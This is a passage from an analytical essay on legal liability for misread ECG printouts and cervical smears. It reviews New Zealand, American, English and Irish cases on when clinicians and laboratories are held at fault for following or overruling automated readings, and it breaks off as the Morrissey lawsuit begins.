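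In case 02HDC01833, a 36-year-old man went to a medical centre in December 2001 with a tight chest and shortness of breath. The ECG machine's printout included "possible lateral infarct", "possible anterior ischaemia" and "Abnormal ECG". The general practitioner remembered reading only "possible left atrial enlargement", a comment on the size of one of the heart's chambers. He also noticed a slight change in one lead but thought it unimportant. He diagnosed a chest infection, prescribed an antibiotic and gave the patient the printout to take home. When the man's wife asked whether the ECG was normal, the doctor told her it was not completely normal but fitted his diagnosis. The man collapsed about an hour after the recording and died that evening of ischaemic heart disease.

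The doctor saw a faxed copy three days later and could not understand how he had missed the abnormalities. He had been concussed in a fight with a neighbour two days before the consultation. The Commissioner accepted that the concussion had affected his reading, but judged him by the standard of a responsible doctor without concussion and found a breach.

The general practitioner who advised the Commissioner called the printed interpretation an extra measure of safety, but said these machines tend to over-interpret, so the reader has to decide whether a reported abnormality matters. He examined the tracing himself and found that it confirmed the printout. He concluded from the tracing that the doctor had fallen well short of the standard, and would presumably have concluded the same if the machine had printed nothing.

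The adviser also thought that the patient's arteries were so blocked that he would probably have died even in hospital. In a negligence lawsuit, that opinion could have defeated the family's claim, because they would have had to prove that the breach caused his death. It did not affect the finding of breach. ACC separately found medical error. The doctor had asked it to do so to avoid delaying the widow's payments.

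The medical centre escaped vicarious liability because it could not reasonably have prevented a doctor who seemed well from making the mistake. That defence comes from the New Zealand statute and is not part of ordinary vicarious liability.

A case from 2007 depended on which ECG printout the doctor had seen. The Health and Disability Commissioner's *Opinion 07HDC20618* (2008) concerns a 59-year-old man who went to an after-hours clinic with what he thought was bad indigestion. The doctor said the nurse had told him that the ECG showed no sign of heart trouble. He noted small changes on it, still suspected a heart problem, and sent the man to hospital. The man's partner drove him there. The ECG he brought with him was marked "Abnormal ECG", and hospital staff recognised that he had acute heart trouble. He had had a heart attack, but he recovered well after treatment to open the artery.

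The doctor said that this was not the ECG he had read. Staff at the clinic routinely pressed "record" twice, to make one tracing for the file and one for the hospital. These were separate recordings made seconds apart, but the doctor, who had worked there for only 12 nights, thought they were copies. The clinic had lost the one from its file. To show that two such recordings could differ in an important way, the doctor produced two other ECGs recorded at the clinic 50 seconds apart. Only the second suggested a heart attack.

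The patient thought the doctor was covering up his mistake, and the Commissioner at first rejected the explanation too. But the clinic's director had also looked at an ECG when the patient first complained, and had seen no heart attack on it. The Commissioner eventually accepted that there had probably been two recordings, and did not find the doctor in breach over his reading. The Commissioner did find a breach over the treatment, because a doctor who suspected heart trouble should have given aspirin and called an ambulance, and recommended a written apology.

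If the doctor had seen only the milder tracing, Steve Searle, who advised the Commissioner, would view his failure to check the other one with mild to moderate disapproval. If the doctor had seen the tracing that went to the hospital, Searle's disapproval would be moderate to severe because of the printed interpretation. Searle acknowledged that computers often report abnormalities that aren't there, but he thought doctors and nurses should not ignore a computer's report unless they were confident they could read the ECG more reliably than the computer.

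This case offers the clearest test for when a reader may overrule the machine, but overconfident doctors pass it, and the emergency physician in the $6 million case was fully confident. Searle partly dealt with this by adding that a doctor who had been confident and wrong would need a review of his ability to read ECGs. In a negligence claim, the doctor would also need reasonable grounds for his confidence.

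In the most recent of the three cases, a doctor attributed an abnormal ECG to the patient's known heart problems. The patient, a woman with a rare genetic disorder and a history of heart surgery, felt heavy and weak after a COVID-19 vaccination. Her ECG form at an urgent care clinic mentioned an infarct at the front of the heart, followed by "consider acute ischemia. Abnormal ECG." The doctor diagnosed anxiety and sent her home. He intended to compare the ECG with an older one or discuss it with the medical director, but forgot when a patient with a head injury arrived. The woman died four days later. The coroner found that she had died of natural causes, and that the direct cause was a blood clot in the lung. A safety board considered a link with the vaccine highly unlikely.

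Vanessa Caldwell, the Deputy Commissioner, found a breach because the doctor had discharged the woman without seeking advice or an earlier ECG for comparison. She did not decide whether either step would have saved the woman, and she recommended only an apology as a remedy.

This machine reading is hard to classify as right or wrong. The machine described the rhythm as sinus tachycardia, which is fast but otherwise normal, while Caldwell's medical adviser saw signs of atrial flutter. The post-mortem found no recent heart attack. But the doctor was obliged to investigate even if the machine's diagnosis was wrong, because the tracing was markedly abnormal and he did not know whether the abnormality was new.

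The doctor had torn up the sheet while clearing out patients' papers, unaware that the electronic file had no copy, and later pieced it together. Before seeing it, the adviser had provisionally thought it reasonable to send the woman home. After seeing it, he called the failure to seek advice at least a moderate departure from accepted practice.

### The printout in American claims

In a lawsuit, the computer's printed reading can show what the doctor had been told. Using it to prove what the tracing showed is harder. A Brooklyn judge considered this problem in *Walker v Quinn* (2024), a case in the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name.

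Ria Walker, a visitor from Trinidad and Tobago, went to an emergency department in July 2018 after several short episodes of chest pain, some at rest. Her ECG showed "borderline T abnormalities", which are slight changes in the wave the heart produces as it recovers after each beat. Her chest X-ray and troponin test were normal, and a standard score put her at low risk. The supervising physician, Antonia Quinn, and a resident sent her home. Walker testified that staff told her the ECG was normal. Fifteen days later she was in another hospital with a heart attack.

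Walker's expert, a heart specialist, thought the doctors should have admitted her, or at least repeated the ECG. The defence argued that the expert had improperly relied on the automated ECG report alone. The judge disagreed, because the expert had also described flattened T waves in the tracing and was qualified to interpret them. She let a jury decide between the two sides' experts on Quinn's care. The claim against the resident failed because he had worked under Quinn's supervision.

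The judge did not have to decide whether an expert could rely on the printout alone, but a patient's lawyer would be taking a risk by trying it. The case also shows that a word like "borderline" can make it hard to say whether a doctor followed the machine or overruled it. Another doctor had confirmed the result, and the defence's expert did not dispute that there were minor, nonspecific changes. The argument was over what Quinn should have done about them.

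A settlement in Massachusetts probably involved a correct machine reading that a doctor replaced with a less serious one. *Fatal Heart Attack Due to Misread EKG* (Thompson, 2023), written by one of the lawyers for the patient's side, describes the case. The patient came to a clinic in February 2020 with fatigue, weakness and shortness of breath. His ECG report listed "A-V dissociation", meaning that the upper and lower chambers of the heart were beating independently. The resident who saw him recorded a milder problem, in which the signal between the chambers slows until a beat drops out, and referred him routinely to cardiology. The supervising doctor agreed without seeing him. A stress test was then cancelled because of the pandemic, and the man died at home in June.

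The plaintiff's expert believed that the ECG showed complete heart block and that the man had needed an urgent referral for a pacemaker. The case settled for $2.5 million soon after it was filed, even though there had been no autopsy and the cause of death was only suspected. Thompson does not say who or what wrote the ECG report. A computer may have written it, since no cardiologist had signed it and a string of diagnoses in that style is typical of a computer.

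*Failure to Diagnose and Provide Follow-up Care Causes Death* describes a verdict of more than $2.5 million for the widow of a 66-year-old journalism professor. The hospital discharged him after deciding that his chest pain did not come from his heart, although one of his ECGs had been "described as abnormal" with a possible infarct. Here too, it is unclear whether a computer or a doctor wrote that description.

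Other New York decisions contain even less information about the machine. In the New York Supreme Court's *Uffelmann-Knipfing v Fernandes* (2013), the experts disagreed over whether a dead man's ECGs had shown ischaemia. The judge discussed their views over 20 pages without mentioning a computer reading, so the case cannot be used as an example of one.

The New York Supreme Court's *Holland v St. Francis Hosp* (2026) quotes what looks like computer text, ending in "Abnormal ECG". Emergency staff contacted the cardiology service immediately, and the experts argued about aspirin, blood thinners, monitoring and the timing of surgery. If a machine wrote the text, its reading was correct and the doctors acted on it, but they still faced a lawsuit over the subsequent care.

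### Where are the false "normal" readings?

None of these cases clearly involves a patient harmed because a doctor accepted a printed "normal". American, British, Canadian or Australian courts may well have ruled on such a case, and insurers may have settled many. Without one to examine, we have to work out the doctor's liability by analogy, from the general duty to read a tracing with reasonable care.

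One reason for the shortage may be that dangerous false "normals" are uncommon among patients who get a "normal" printout, as emergency-department figures from Deutsch and colleagues suggest. The evidence is less reassuring if one starts with patients who turn out to have a blocked artery. *Computer Interpreted ECGs Sometimes Miss Acute Coronary Occlusion* describes such patients whose first ECG the computer had called normal. In nearly two-thirds of these cases, doctors called in the catheterization team without any computer report of a classic heart attack, relying on other signs such as changes in the ECG, persistent pain or poor movement of the heart wall. This may also help explain the shortage, because a patient whose doctor catches the machine's mistake in time has little reason to sue.

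Other cases are hard to find because a settlement before trial produces no judgment and a jury normally gives a verdict without reasons. The *Walker* ruling exists only because the defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case before trial. Many of the other stories come from newsletters and lawyers' websites, whose authors choose cases that teach a lesson or attract clients, and a doctor who rejected the computer's reading makes a more memorable story than one who agreed with it.

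The lawyers on both sides of a false-"normal" case may also prefer not to mention the printout. If the doctor tells the jury that the computer agreed with him, they may wonder whether he looked at the tracing at all. The patient's lawyer does not want to tell the jury that a computer made the same mistake. The case may then be recorded simply as a misread ECG. *Uffelmann-Knipfing* could be an example, but the judge's decision does not show whether it is.

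### Is overruling the machine punished more?

The cases in which the printed words are known, or can reasonably be guessed, fall mostly on one side.

| Case | Closest combination | Result | Did the case depend on the printed words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 million settlement | Machine right, overruled | Paid before trial | No. Experts on both sides saw ischaemia in the tracing. |
| 02HDC01833 | Machine right, mostly unread | Breach | No. The adviser relied on the tracing. |
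| 07HDC20618 | Machine right, but the doctor probably saw another sheet | No breach over the reading | They would have made the fault more serious if he had seen them. |
| Death after vaccination | Machine partly right, explained away | Breach | No. The tracing was markedly abnormal. |
| *Walker v Quinn* | Unclear, because the reading was "borderline" | Left to a jury | No. The expert described the tracing independently. |
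| Massachusetts settlement | Machine probably right, watered down | $2.5 million paid | Unclear. The plaintiff's expert relied on the ECG findings. |

No doctor in the table was found at fault merely for disagreeing with a computer. In the ECG cases where a doctor was found in breach, an expert had examined the tracing and thought it plainly abnormal. Doctors were often criticized for stopping too soon, when an old ECG, a repeat recording or a call to a specialist might have settled the doubt. *Computer Interpreted Diagnostics Contradicts Doctors Diagnosis*, an article from the Virginia law firm Michie Hamlett, makes the same criticism of a doctor who rejected the computer's reading and did not order a troponin test.

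Counting cases cannot show that the law treats overruling the computer more harshly, because doctors may make that mistake more often. In the trial of hospital residents described earlier, those who saw the computer's interpretation misread 32% of tracings when it was right and 52% when it was wrong. As a rough illustration, if a computer is wrong on 100 of every 1,000 tracings, doctors with those error rates would make 288 mistakes where it was right (32% of 900) and 52 where it was wrong (52% of 100). The first kind of mistake would outnumber the second by more than five to one even if juries and insurers had no bias.

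The result depends heavily on how often the machine is wrong. If it were wrong in 39% of cases, as in the Polish study, the two kinds of mistake would be about equally common, at 195 and 203. Residents also make more errors than experienced readers, and most misread tracings injure nobody. The calculation shows only that we should expect many cases about overruled machines if the machines are fairly reliable.

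The size of the payments is no better a guide. The $6 million went to a man who lost his health and career at 34, and a doctor who caused the same injury by accepting a false "normal" might have had to pay as much.

The cases support the idea that a patient has better evidence when the doctor overruled a correct printout. Doctors accused of missing something on an ECG often reply that the abnormality is obvious only with hindsight. A correct printout is a strong answer to that, because the machine produced it before anyone knew what would happen to the patient. It also describes the abnormality in plain words for jurors who cannot read an ECG. A patient whose doctor agreed with a wrong printout has no such evidence.

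A doctor deciding whether to disagree with the machine may worry as much about better evidence as about a stricter rule, since both make it more likely that a mistake will end in a payment. That is one reason Pilcher advises doctors to write down why they disagree. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need insurers' closed files, including those that ended without payment, with the original printout in each. The researcher would then have to compare patients with similar injuries whose doctors had either rejected a correct "abnormal" or accepted a false "normal". Experiments with mock jurors are quicker, because researchers can change the printout and keep everything else the same.

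## Who answers for a misread cervical smear: the screener, the pathologist or the laboratory?

When an American laboratory overlooks cancer on a cervical smear, the laboratory is the most likely to pay damages. It usually employs the cytotechnologist who missed the abnormal cells, so it is vicariously liable for the cytotechnologist's negligence. The patient can also sue the cytotechnologist, but will have more trouble holding a pathologist liable if the pathologist never looked at the slide, even if the pathologist's name is on the report. Courts have dealt with smears more directly than with ECG printouts. In an Ohio case, an expert went back to the imager to see what it showed of the patient's slide.

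### How the federal rules divide the work

Federal rules let a cytotechnologist report a plainly negative smear alone, so the person who misreads a smear as negative is usually not a doctor.

Gatter (2003), a pathologist and lawyer, writes in *Pap test perils* that a patient will generally fail if she accuses a pathologist of misreading a slide that the pathologist never examined. The patient can still argue that the pathologist is answerable for the cytotechnologist under agency law, which makes people responsible for those who act on their behalf, or that the pathologist was careless in hiring, supervising or setting procedures.

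The agency argument depends on whether the pathologist employs the cytotechnologist. A pathologist who runs a small practice may do so, but a salaried pathologist at a large commercial laboratory is only a fellow employee. The supervision argument is also limited, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) gave day-to-day oversight to a general supervisor, who followed policies set by the technical supervisor, in practice a pathologist. The pathologist might therefore blame the general supervisor for lapses in daily oversight, but could hardly do so for a flawed policy.

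*Unreported abnormal Pap smear blamed in death* (OBG Management, 2003) describes a St. Louis case in which a cytotechnologist had reported a woman's 1994 smear as normal, and her family argued that a pathologist would have found the abnormal cells. That may be true, but the federal rules don't require a pathologist to look at every negative smear. The family would have a better argument if the cytotechnologist had noted reactive changes, which a pathologist must confirm, and nobody had referred the slide. In a *Statement of Deficiencies* (2024), federal inspectors criticized one laboratory for failing to ensure that a pathologist confirmed such slides, and for its records of slides examined and hours worked.

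The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard; Cytotechnologist responsibilities* requires cytotechnologists to document their results, the hours they spend examining slides and the number of slides they examine each day, including those for other employers. In a lawsuit, a patient's lawyer can use these figures to argue that a cytotechnologist was overworked and that the laboratory knew it.

### The real "Kelsy" case

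Gatter illustrates his points with a patient he calls Ms. Kelsy. He changed the names, but the dates of the smears, the size of the laboratory and the disputes over evidence match those Chief Justice Miller (1993) described in *Sander v. Geib, Elston, Frost Professional Ass'n*, a South Dakota Supreme Court decision.

Between 1977 and 1987, Kimberlee Sander's family doctor sent seven of her smears to the Clinical Laboratory of the Black Hills, where two cytotechnologists handled about 18,000 smears a year. The laboratory reported the first six as "Class I Negative". In September 1987 she went to her doctor with pelvic pain, and a specialist found advanced cervical cancer. She died a year later, aged 34, leaving a husband and three children.

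After the diagnosis, the laboratory re-examined her 1986 smear. One of its pathologists and a cytotechnologist now thought cancer was present or highly likely. Another pathologist there, James Rud, saw mild to moderate precancerous changes. Pathologists at the University of Minnesota found abnormal cells on the 1984 smear as well.

Every report carried a pathologist's signature, whether or not a pathologist had seen the slide. The 1984 report carried the signature of a Dr. Kelley, who testified that he had never looked at that smear under the microscope. The trial judge dismissed the claim against him because the time for suing him personally had run out, so the case did not decide whether signing a report on an unseen slide would have made him liable.

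Sander's lawyers could have argued that the signature led her doctor to believe a pathologist had judged the smear. But they would have needed to show that the doctor would have acted differently had he known that none had, which is doubtful if other laboratories worked the same way. A cardiologist who confirms ECGs is in a weaker position than Kelley, because the cardiologist's job is to read each tracing before signing, whereas nobody expected Kelley to examine every negative smear.

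Rud had looked at only part of the 1986 slide. The cytotechnologist had noted "moderate inflammation", and Rud checked all such slides to see how much inflammation there was. He did not search for abnormal cells. Gatter thinks Rud should have reviewed the whole slide once he had it in front of him. At trial Rud acknowledged that the laboratory should have caught the abnormal cells and could not explain why it had not.

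Rud did more than the laboratory's routine required, which made him easier to blame than a colleague who never examined the slide. He could say that he had taken on only a narrow task, but jurors may not sympathize with a doctor who had the slide under his microscope and didn't look for cancer.

The jury awarded $3.7 million. The remaining parties had already agreed that any judgment would be against the laboratory alone, so the verdict does not show how much the jurors blamed Rud, the cytotechnologist or the management.

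That agreement mattered because South Dakota limited malpractice awards against doctors, hospitals and any "other practitioner of the healing arts" to $1 million. The trial judge reduced the award accordingly, but the Supreme Court restored the full sum because the laboratory was a corporation and only a human being can be a "practitioner". Under such a law, a patient might recover more from the laboratory than from the person who misread her slide. But the court added that the limit would apply separately to the patient's own claim and to each relative's, so the individuals might have owed well over $1 million in total.

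### Old slides and a colleague's complaints

The laboratory's lawyers tried to keep the 1984 smear out of the case. South Dakota gave patients two years from the alleged malpractice to sue, and Sander did not sue until July 1988. The laboratory argued that she had gone only for routine checks, so no course of treatment extended the deadline.

The court disagreed. Sander's doctor had sent all her smears to the same laboratory for years and relied on its reports to decide what to do next. She sought no other test for cervical cancer because the reports were negative. The judges regarded this as continuing treatment, even though nobody at the laboratory treated her in the ordinary sense. Most of the decisions the laboratory cited came from New York, where a statute expressly prevents check-up visits from extending the deadline.

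According to Gatter, the family argued that Sander would have had at least a 90% chance of survival if the laboratory had found the abnormality in 1984. By the time doctors diagnosed her cancer in 1987, her chance of surviving five years was 20 to 25%. Without the 1984 smear, the family would have had a claim for about one year's delay, and probably much lower damages.

The ruling kept the laboratory in the case but did not help the family against Kelley. Miller does not explain the difference. A likely reason is that Kelley left the laboratory at the end of 1984, which ended his part in Sander's care.

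Gatter is uneasy about the result. Women have many smears over many years, so a laboratory can face claims over much older work than a pathologist who reads a single breast biopsy would. He accepts the rule provided courts also recognize how often competent readers miss something on a smear. If a laboratory bought an imager partway through a patient's history, it might have to defend in the same trial readings made with and without the machine.

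The family also wanted the jury to hear about the cytotechnologist who had screened the 1984 and 1986 smears. A co-worker testified that the cytotechnologist was "sloppy" and hurried through slides, and said she had reported this to a supervisor. Courts don't normally allow evidence of someone's general carelessness to prove carelessness on a particular day. But the family had also accused the laboratory of failing to monitor its staff, and the complaint was relevant to that claim.

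The jurors probably didn't keep the two questions separate. The family's lawyer told them in closing that a screener must not "rush through screening", and the laboratory asked for a new trial. The Supreme Court refused, partly because other witnesses had testified repeatedly that the laboratory didn't always examine whole slides. Gatter thinks the laboratory might have helped its case by showing that it had investigated the co-worker's complaint.

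### How later plaintiffs and juries assigned blame

In *Adams v. Laboratory Corporation of America* (11th Cir. 2014), a Georgia woman and her husband sued only the laboratory company, LabCorp. She had five smears between January 2006 and September 2008, and doctors found her cancer in 2009, after it had spread. LabCorp's pathologists did not see slides that its cytotechnologists passed as normal, so the dispute was over what a competent cytotechnologist would have noticed. The expert who testified about this, however, was a pathologist who had trained cytotechnologists for over 40 years.

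In Florida, Darian Wisekal's estate sued both LabCorp and the cytotechnologist over a 2008 smear. In what is evidently the same case, described by the malpractice lawyer Collins, the jury put 75% of the fault on the cytotechnologist and 25% on the patient, whom the laboratory had criticized for not having follow-up examinations over the next two years. That reduced the $20.9 million verdict to $15.8 million, the figure given by Podhurst Orseck, one of the estate's law firms. But in *Wisekal v. Laboratory Corporation of America Holdings*, Judge Hurley then granted a defense motion for a smaller award or, alternatively, a new trial, so neither figure is necessarily what the family received.

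Collins also describes a New Jersey trial in which the jury assigned 50% of the fault to the laboratory, 40% to the gynecologist and 10% to the patient. The laboratory had already settled for an undisclosed amount. The patient had not returned for a repeat smear after an abnormal result in 2001, and the gynecologist had ordered no further tests when she came back with symptoms in 2007. A negative smear does not necessarily protect a doctor whose patient has symptoms.

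Courts don't always let a laboratory blame the patient. Gatter cites a 1998 decision, *Hawkins v Pathology Associates of Greenville*, in which the laboratory's side argued that the patient was at fault for not having regular smears. The court rejected this because any standard requiring yearly smears applied to doctors, not patients.

A pathologist who does examine the slide is much more exposed to liability. Gatter (2003), in *Word and deed Pap test malpractice case turns on lack of followup*, describes such a case, in which the patient is also called Ms. Kelsy. The pathologist had reported a low-grade abnormality and recommended a closer examination of the cervix to rule out something worse. Twelve months later the patient had invasive cancer. Her estate dropped its claims against the cytotechnologist, the laboratory and its director, who had never seen the smear, and went to trial against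 the pathologist and the gynecologist.

The jury cleared both doctors, but an appeal court found that the trial judge had asked the jury the wrong question about the pathologist. Jurors should have considered whether the diagnosis was negligent separately from the recommendation, because good advice in the pathologist's note could not excuse a negligent diagnosis.

### When an imager chose the fields

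When abnormal cells are missed on a smear read with an imager, the patient can't know whom to blame without finding out whether the cells were in the fields the machine selected.

Judge Sargus's 2018 ruling in an Ohio case, *Peters v. DCL Med. Labs. LLC*, describes a smear that Amanda Peters had in July 2008. The cytotechnologist, Cathy King, screened it with a ThinPrep imager in 1 minute 19 seconds and reported it as negative. Doctors diagnosed Peters with cervical cancer in December 2009, and she died in 2014. Her husband sued King and LabCorp, which had taken over the laboratory.

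His expert was Martha Pitman, the director of cytopathology at Massachusetts General Hospital. In 2016 she examined the slide with a ThinPrep imager at LabCorp's premises in West Virginia and found abnormal cells in the 22 fields. In her opinion, King should have noticed them, screened the whole slide by hand and passed it to a pathologist. Pitman thought the short screening time partly explained why King had not.

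LabCorp and King asked Sargus to exclude Pitman's evidence and to rule in their favor without a trial. He refused both requests. He granted part of the husband's request for judgment on liability and denied the rest. The ruling shows that evidence of what the imager displayed can get a patient past an early attempt to end the case.

If Pitman was right, the imager worked correctly and King could not blame a machine error. LabCorp would be vicariously liable for her negligence. A pathologist who never received the slide could be liable only for poor supervision or as King's employer.

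King spent 79 seconds on 22 fields, or about three and a half seconds per field. This is less damning than it sounds, because the imager is meant to spare the cytotechnologist the rest of the slide. To judge whether King rushed, we would need to know how long careful cytotechnologists usually spend on 22 fields. Still, a time recorded to the second is better evidence than a colleague's recollection that someone was sloppy.

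Suppose that all 22 fields had been normal and the abnormal cells lay elsewhere on the slide. A cytotechnologist who examined the fields carefully and stopped there would have followed the procedure that the FDA approved. It would be difficult to call that careless unless something, such as a note that the gynecologist had seen a growth, gave reason to look further. If no employee was negligent, the laboratory would not be vicariously liable. These conclusions come from ordinary negligence principles, not from a decided imager case.

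The patient would then need to find a fault in how the laboratory ran the machine. Federal rules require a laboratory to follow the manufacturer's instructions for an automated or semi-automated device. If the staff prepared the slide badly or ignored a fault in the scanner, the laboratory could be negligent even though the cytotechnologist did everything right. Otherwise, the patient may have to sue the manufacturer, or may have no claim at all. If the same cytotechnologist had screened the slide by hand, he or she would have been responsible for the whole slide, and the patient might have had a good claim.

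Hologic's newer Genius system displays the whole slide, so it would be a little harder to argue that the machine had not shown the cells. But a laboratory could still argue that a careful user who saw nothing doubtful in the gallery had no reason to search further.

A patient might also complain that the laboratory rescreened too few of its negative smears. At Sander's laboratory, the accepted standard was one in ten, but according to the log from around the time of her 1984 smear, a pathologist had looked at only about one in seventy. That is good evidence of poor management, but causation is harder to prove. If a laboratory picks one negative smear in ten at random, any particular smear has a 90% chance of not being rescreened. Most patients therefore could not prove that proper rescreening would probably have caught their cancer. A woman at higher risk has a somewhat better argument, because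 the rescreened smears must include some from such patients.

A cytotechnologist can be at fault in two ways for not doing a full manual screen. One who recognized abnormal cells in a field and went no further would plainly have breached the device's procedure. If the cytotechnologist mistook the cells for normal ones, he or she would not have known that the procedure called for a full screen, so the patient would have to prove that the mistake itself was careless. Pitman's criticism of King was of this second kind.

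The laboratory may also have discouraged full screens. Federal guidance sets a daily limit of 100 slides for complete manual review but allows more with some devices that show only part of each slide. A cytotechnologist with a demanding target therefore has a reason not to find anything that would trigger a full screen. If a supervising pathologist set that target, a patient could accuse the pathologist of negligence without claiming that the pathologist ever saw her slide.

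State rules can help show what good supervision involves. The New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2026) requires laboratories to assess screeners at least every six months, and at least every three months during their first year with a semi-automated device. The department's earlier standards (2016) also required reports on cervical smears to indicate the instrumented method, which helps patients find out that a machine was involved.

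An imager's scan repeated years later may differ from the original, because stain can fade and a recalibrated machine may not select exactly the same fields. Pitman examined Peters's slide almost eight years after King did. A laboratory that had kept the original coordinates could show which fields its cytotechnologist had seen, and that might help either side.

### Could it be negligent not to use a machine?

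In the 1990s, lawyers and doctors debated whether failing to offer automated screening could be negligent. Two systems were on the American market. PAPNET rechecked smears that a cytotechnologist had already called negative, and a cytotechnologist looked again if it detected abnormal cells. AutoPap could also do the first screening.

The case for automated screening began with the number of human mistakes. Relias Media's 1998 article *Automated Pap screening might lower liability risk* cites a National Institutes of Health report that even a skilled and diligent technician could have a false-negative rate of 20%. About half of those errors came from poor samples, which rescreening could not correct. In the other half, someone had overlooked abnormal cells, and a second check by computer might find some of them.

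Oncology News International's *Reducing Malpractice Risk From False-Negative Pap Smear Tests*, also from 1998, went furthest. It suggested that as the technology spread, the standard of care might shift until a patient could claim negligence if a doctor failed to recommend automated screening. It advised doctors to tell patients about the option even if their own laboratory did not offer it, because a patient who had declined to pay for it would find it hard to argue negligence later.

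Jack Bierig, the lawyer for the College of American Pathologists, told Relias Media that the PAPNET machine was definitely not the standard of care, and that laboratories have no duty to use a new technology just because it exists or catches some errors. Neil Rosen, a lawyer who had handled smear cases, agreed, but said that a laboratory that did use the machine would have to use it correctly. Bierig was speaking for the pathologists who would have been sued, but American courts do generally judge doctors by accepted professional practice, and few people could have called using PAPNET accepted practice in 1998.

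Cost was a reasonable objection too. A clinic in Pensacola, Florida, considered PAPNET in 1997 and decided against charging patients about $40 each for a check that its pathologists did not strongly support. It preferred to focus on getting women to come back every year.

*ECRI* (1998), a summary of a report by ECRI, a nonprofit that analyzes medical devices, explains that gynecologists who heard about automated screening from pathologists might worry about being sued if they did not tell their patients about it. ECRI thought it unclear whether gynecologists had a duty to tell patients, and did not regard automated screening as a mandatory part of a cancer screening program.

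These publications predicted what courts might do. None cites a court that had accepted the argument, and it is uncertain whether one later did. The dispute in *Peters* was about how a cytotechnologist had used an imager, not about a laboratory's failure to have one.

The argument would be stronger today because, as Sargus noted, many laboratories use image-guided screening, so a patient could say that accepted practice has changed. But she would still have to prove causation. If the ThinPrep imager caught every abnormal smear that manual screening caught, the detection rates in its clinical study imply that it would also have caught only about a quarter of those that manual screening missed. The true share could be higher, since the two methods may miss different slides, but average detection rates alone would not show that the imager would probably have saved a particular patient.

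She would do better to have an expert put her own slide through an imager, as Pitman did. If abnormal cells appeared in the fields it selected, that would be good evidence that an imager would have brought them to someone's attention. She would still have to persuade the court that a competent laboratory would have been using an imager when it read her smear.

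## How do courts tell a careless miss on a slide from an unavoidable one?

Even careful screeners miss some abnormal smears. British national standards published in 1996 expected a primary screener, the person who reads the slide first, to detect 85 to 95% of them. When a woman develops cancer after a negative report, the report alone doesn't show whether the screener was careless or made a mistake that a careful screener could have made. English judges set out a method for telling these apart in 1999, and an Irish judge adopted it 20 years later.

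### Three questions about four slides

In *Penney & Ors v East Kent Health Authority* (1999), the Court of Appeal considered claims by Sandra Penney, Helen Palmer and Lesley Cannon over four smears taken between 1989 and 1992. Screeners at a hospital laboratory in Kent had reported all four as negative. All three women later developed an invasive cancer of the gland cells inside the cervix, which smears detect less reliably than the more common kind of cervical cancer, and had surgery that included a hysterectomy.

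An official inquiry had already criticized the laboratory for poor management and years of misreported smears. The trial judge, Peppitt, treated the inquiry only as background, because its findings were not evidence about these slides. None of the screeners testified. Peppitt had to decide from the slides and the opinions of five pathologists who disagreed about them.

English law normally protects a doctor who acted as a responsible body of other doctors would have acted, even if some doctors disapprove. Lawyers call this the Bolam test, after a 1957 case. The health authority had respected experts who said that a competent screener of the time could have passed the slides as negative, and it argued that this was a good defence. The Court of Appeal held that the judge had three questions to answer:

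1. What did the slide show?
2. Could a screener taking reasonable care have failed to see it?
3. Could a reasonably competent screener, aware of what a careful screener would have seen, have treated the slide as negative?

What the slide showed is a question of fact, so the judge has to decide which experts are more likely to be right. The authority could not win that point merely by producing distinguished experts who saw the slide differently. Their support counted for more on the question of what a competent screener should have noticed and done, but even there a judge may reject an expert opinion that has no logical basis.

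Cannon's claim depended mainly on what her slide showed. Her experts saw severely abnormal cell nuclei. The authority's experts saw less obvious changes, possibly caused by inflammation, and thought a screener could be excused for passing them. Judge Peppitt preferred her experts' description and found that the abnormalities should have been clear to a screener. The opinion of the authority's experts then did little to help its defence, because they had excused a screener for missing milder changes than the ones he found.

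On Palmer's 1989 slide, the experts disagreed about whether a careful screener could have overlooked eight clumps of cells. One pathologist said they were readily visible at low magnification, while another thought they were small enough to miss altogether. Peppitt decided that the screener should have spotted them. He did not accept that a screener should have recognized them as possibly precancerous, but he thought a screener who could not judge what they meant should have passed the slide on.

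Nobody suggested that a careful screener could have missed the abnormal cells on Penney's slide. The experts agreed that the slide was not normal and contained four or five inflamed groups of gland cells. The authority's experts said that no one could have expected a screener in 1993 to tell whether the changes were precancerous or a harmless reaction. Peppitt accepted this but concluded that a screener who could not tell the difference could not rule out precancerous changes, and so should have classified the smear as at least "borderline". That would have led to a repeat test.

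That reasoning is persuasive when everyone agrees that the slide was abnormal, but less so for Palmer's 1990 slide, on which the experts' opinions ranged from an urgent referral to a negative report. The Court of Appeal thought this disagreement supported the view that no screener could treat the cells as harmless. If judges applied that idea to every disputed slide, a patient could win by finding a respectable expert who disagreed with the laboratory's expert.

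The judges limited that risk by stressing that their decision covered only these four slides, on which Peppitt had found obvious abnormalities. They also said that a later cancer does not prove a negative report was negligent. But they let Palmer's lawyer point to her cancer as consistent with what her experts saw on the 1990 slide, which gave hindsight a small role in deciding the facts.

### Where "absolute confidence" came from

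Peppitt relied on what he called the "absolute confidence" test. It came from an exchange with Elizabeth Hudson, an expert for the health authority who regularly helped to train screeners. She agreed with him that screeners should pass a slide on unless they were absolutely confident that it was normal. The Court of Appeal described the phrase as shorthand for an approach that all the experts had endorsed.

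The authority objected that screeners who referred every doubtful slide would overload the service and frighten healthy women. The judges answered that a false negative can kill. A false alarm does no harm if the checker or pathologist corrects it, and if they don't, the woman has some anxiety and a repeat smear 6 to 12 months later. The argument works well for primary screeners, who can pass the slide to somebody else, but it would be harder to apply to the pathologist who makes the final decision.

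The phrase refers to the standard of a competent screener, though it is easily misread as a rule about the actual screener's state of mind. A careless screener may feel completely confident, but that is no defence if a competent one would have had doubts. A screener who reasonably fails to notice a few unusual cells has no doubts to act on. The Irish courts had to deal with both situations in one case.

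### Ruth Morrissey's two slides

Ruth Morrissey had smears in August 2009 and August 2012 through CervicalCheck, Ireland's national screening programme. The Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the public health service, had contracted the laboratory work out to private companies. A Quest Diagnostics laboratory in the United States read the 2009 slide, and Medlab Pathology in Dublin read the 2012 slide. Both reported negative results. Doctors diagnosed her with cervical cancer in 2014, and it later came back and spread.

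After the diagnosis, each company reviewed its own slide and concluded that the original result was wrong. CervicalCheck had the review results by 2015, but nobody told Morrissey until 2018. She and her husband Paul sued the HSE and both laboratories.

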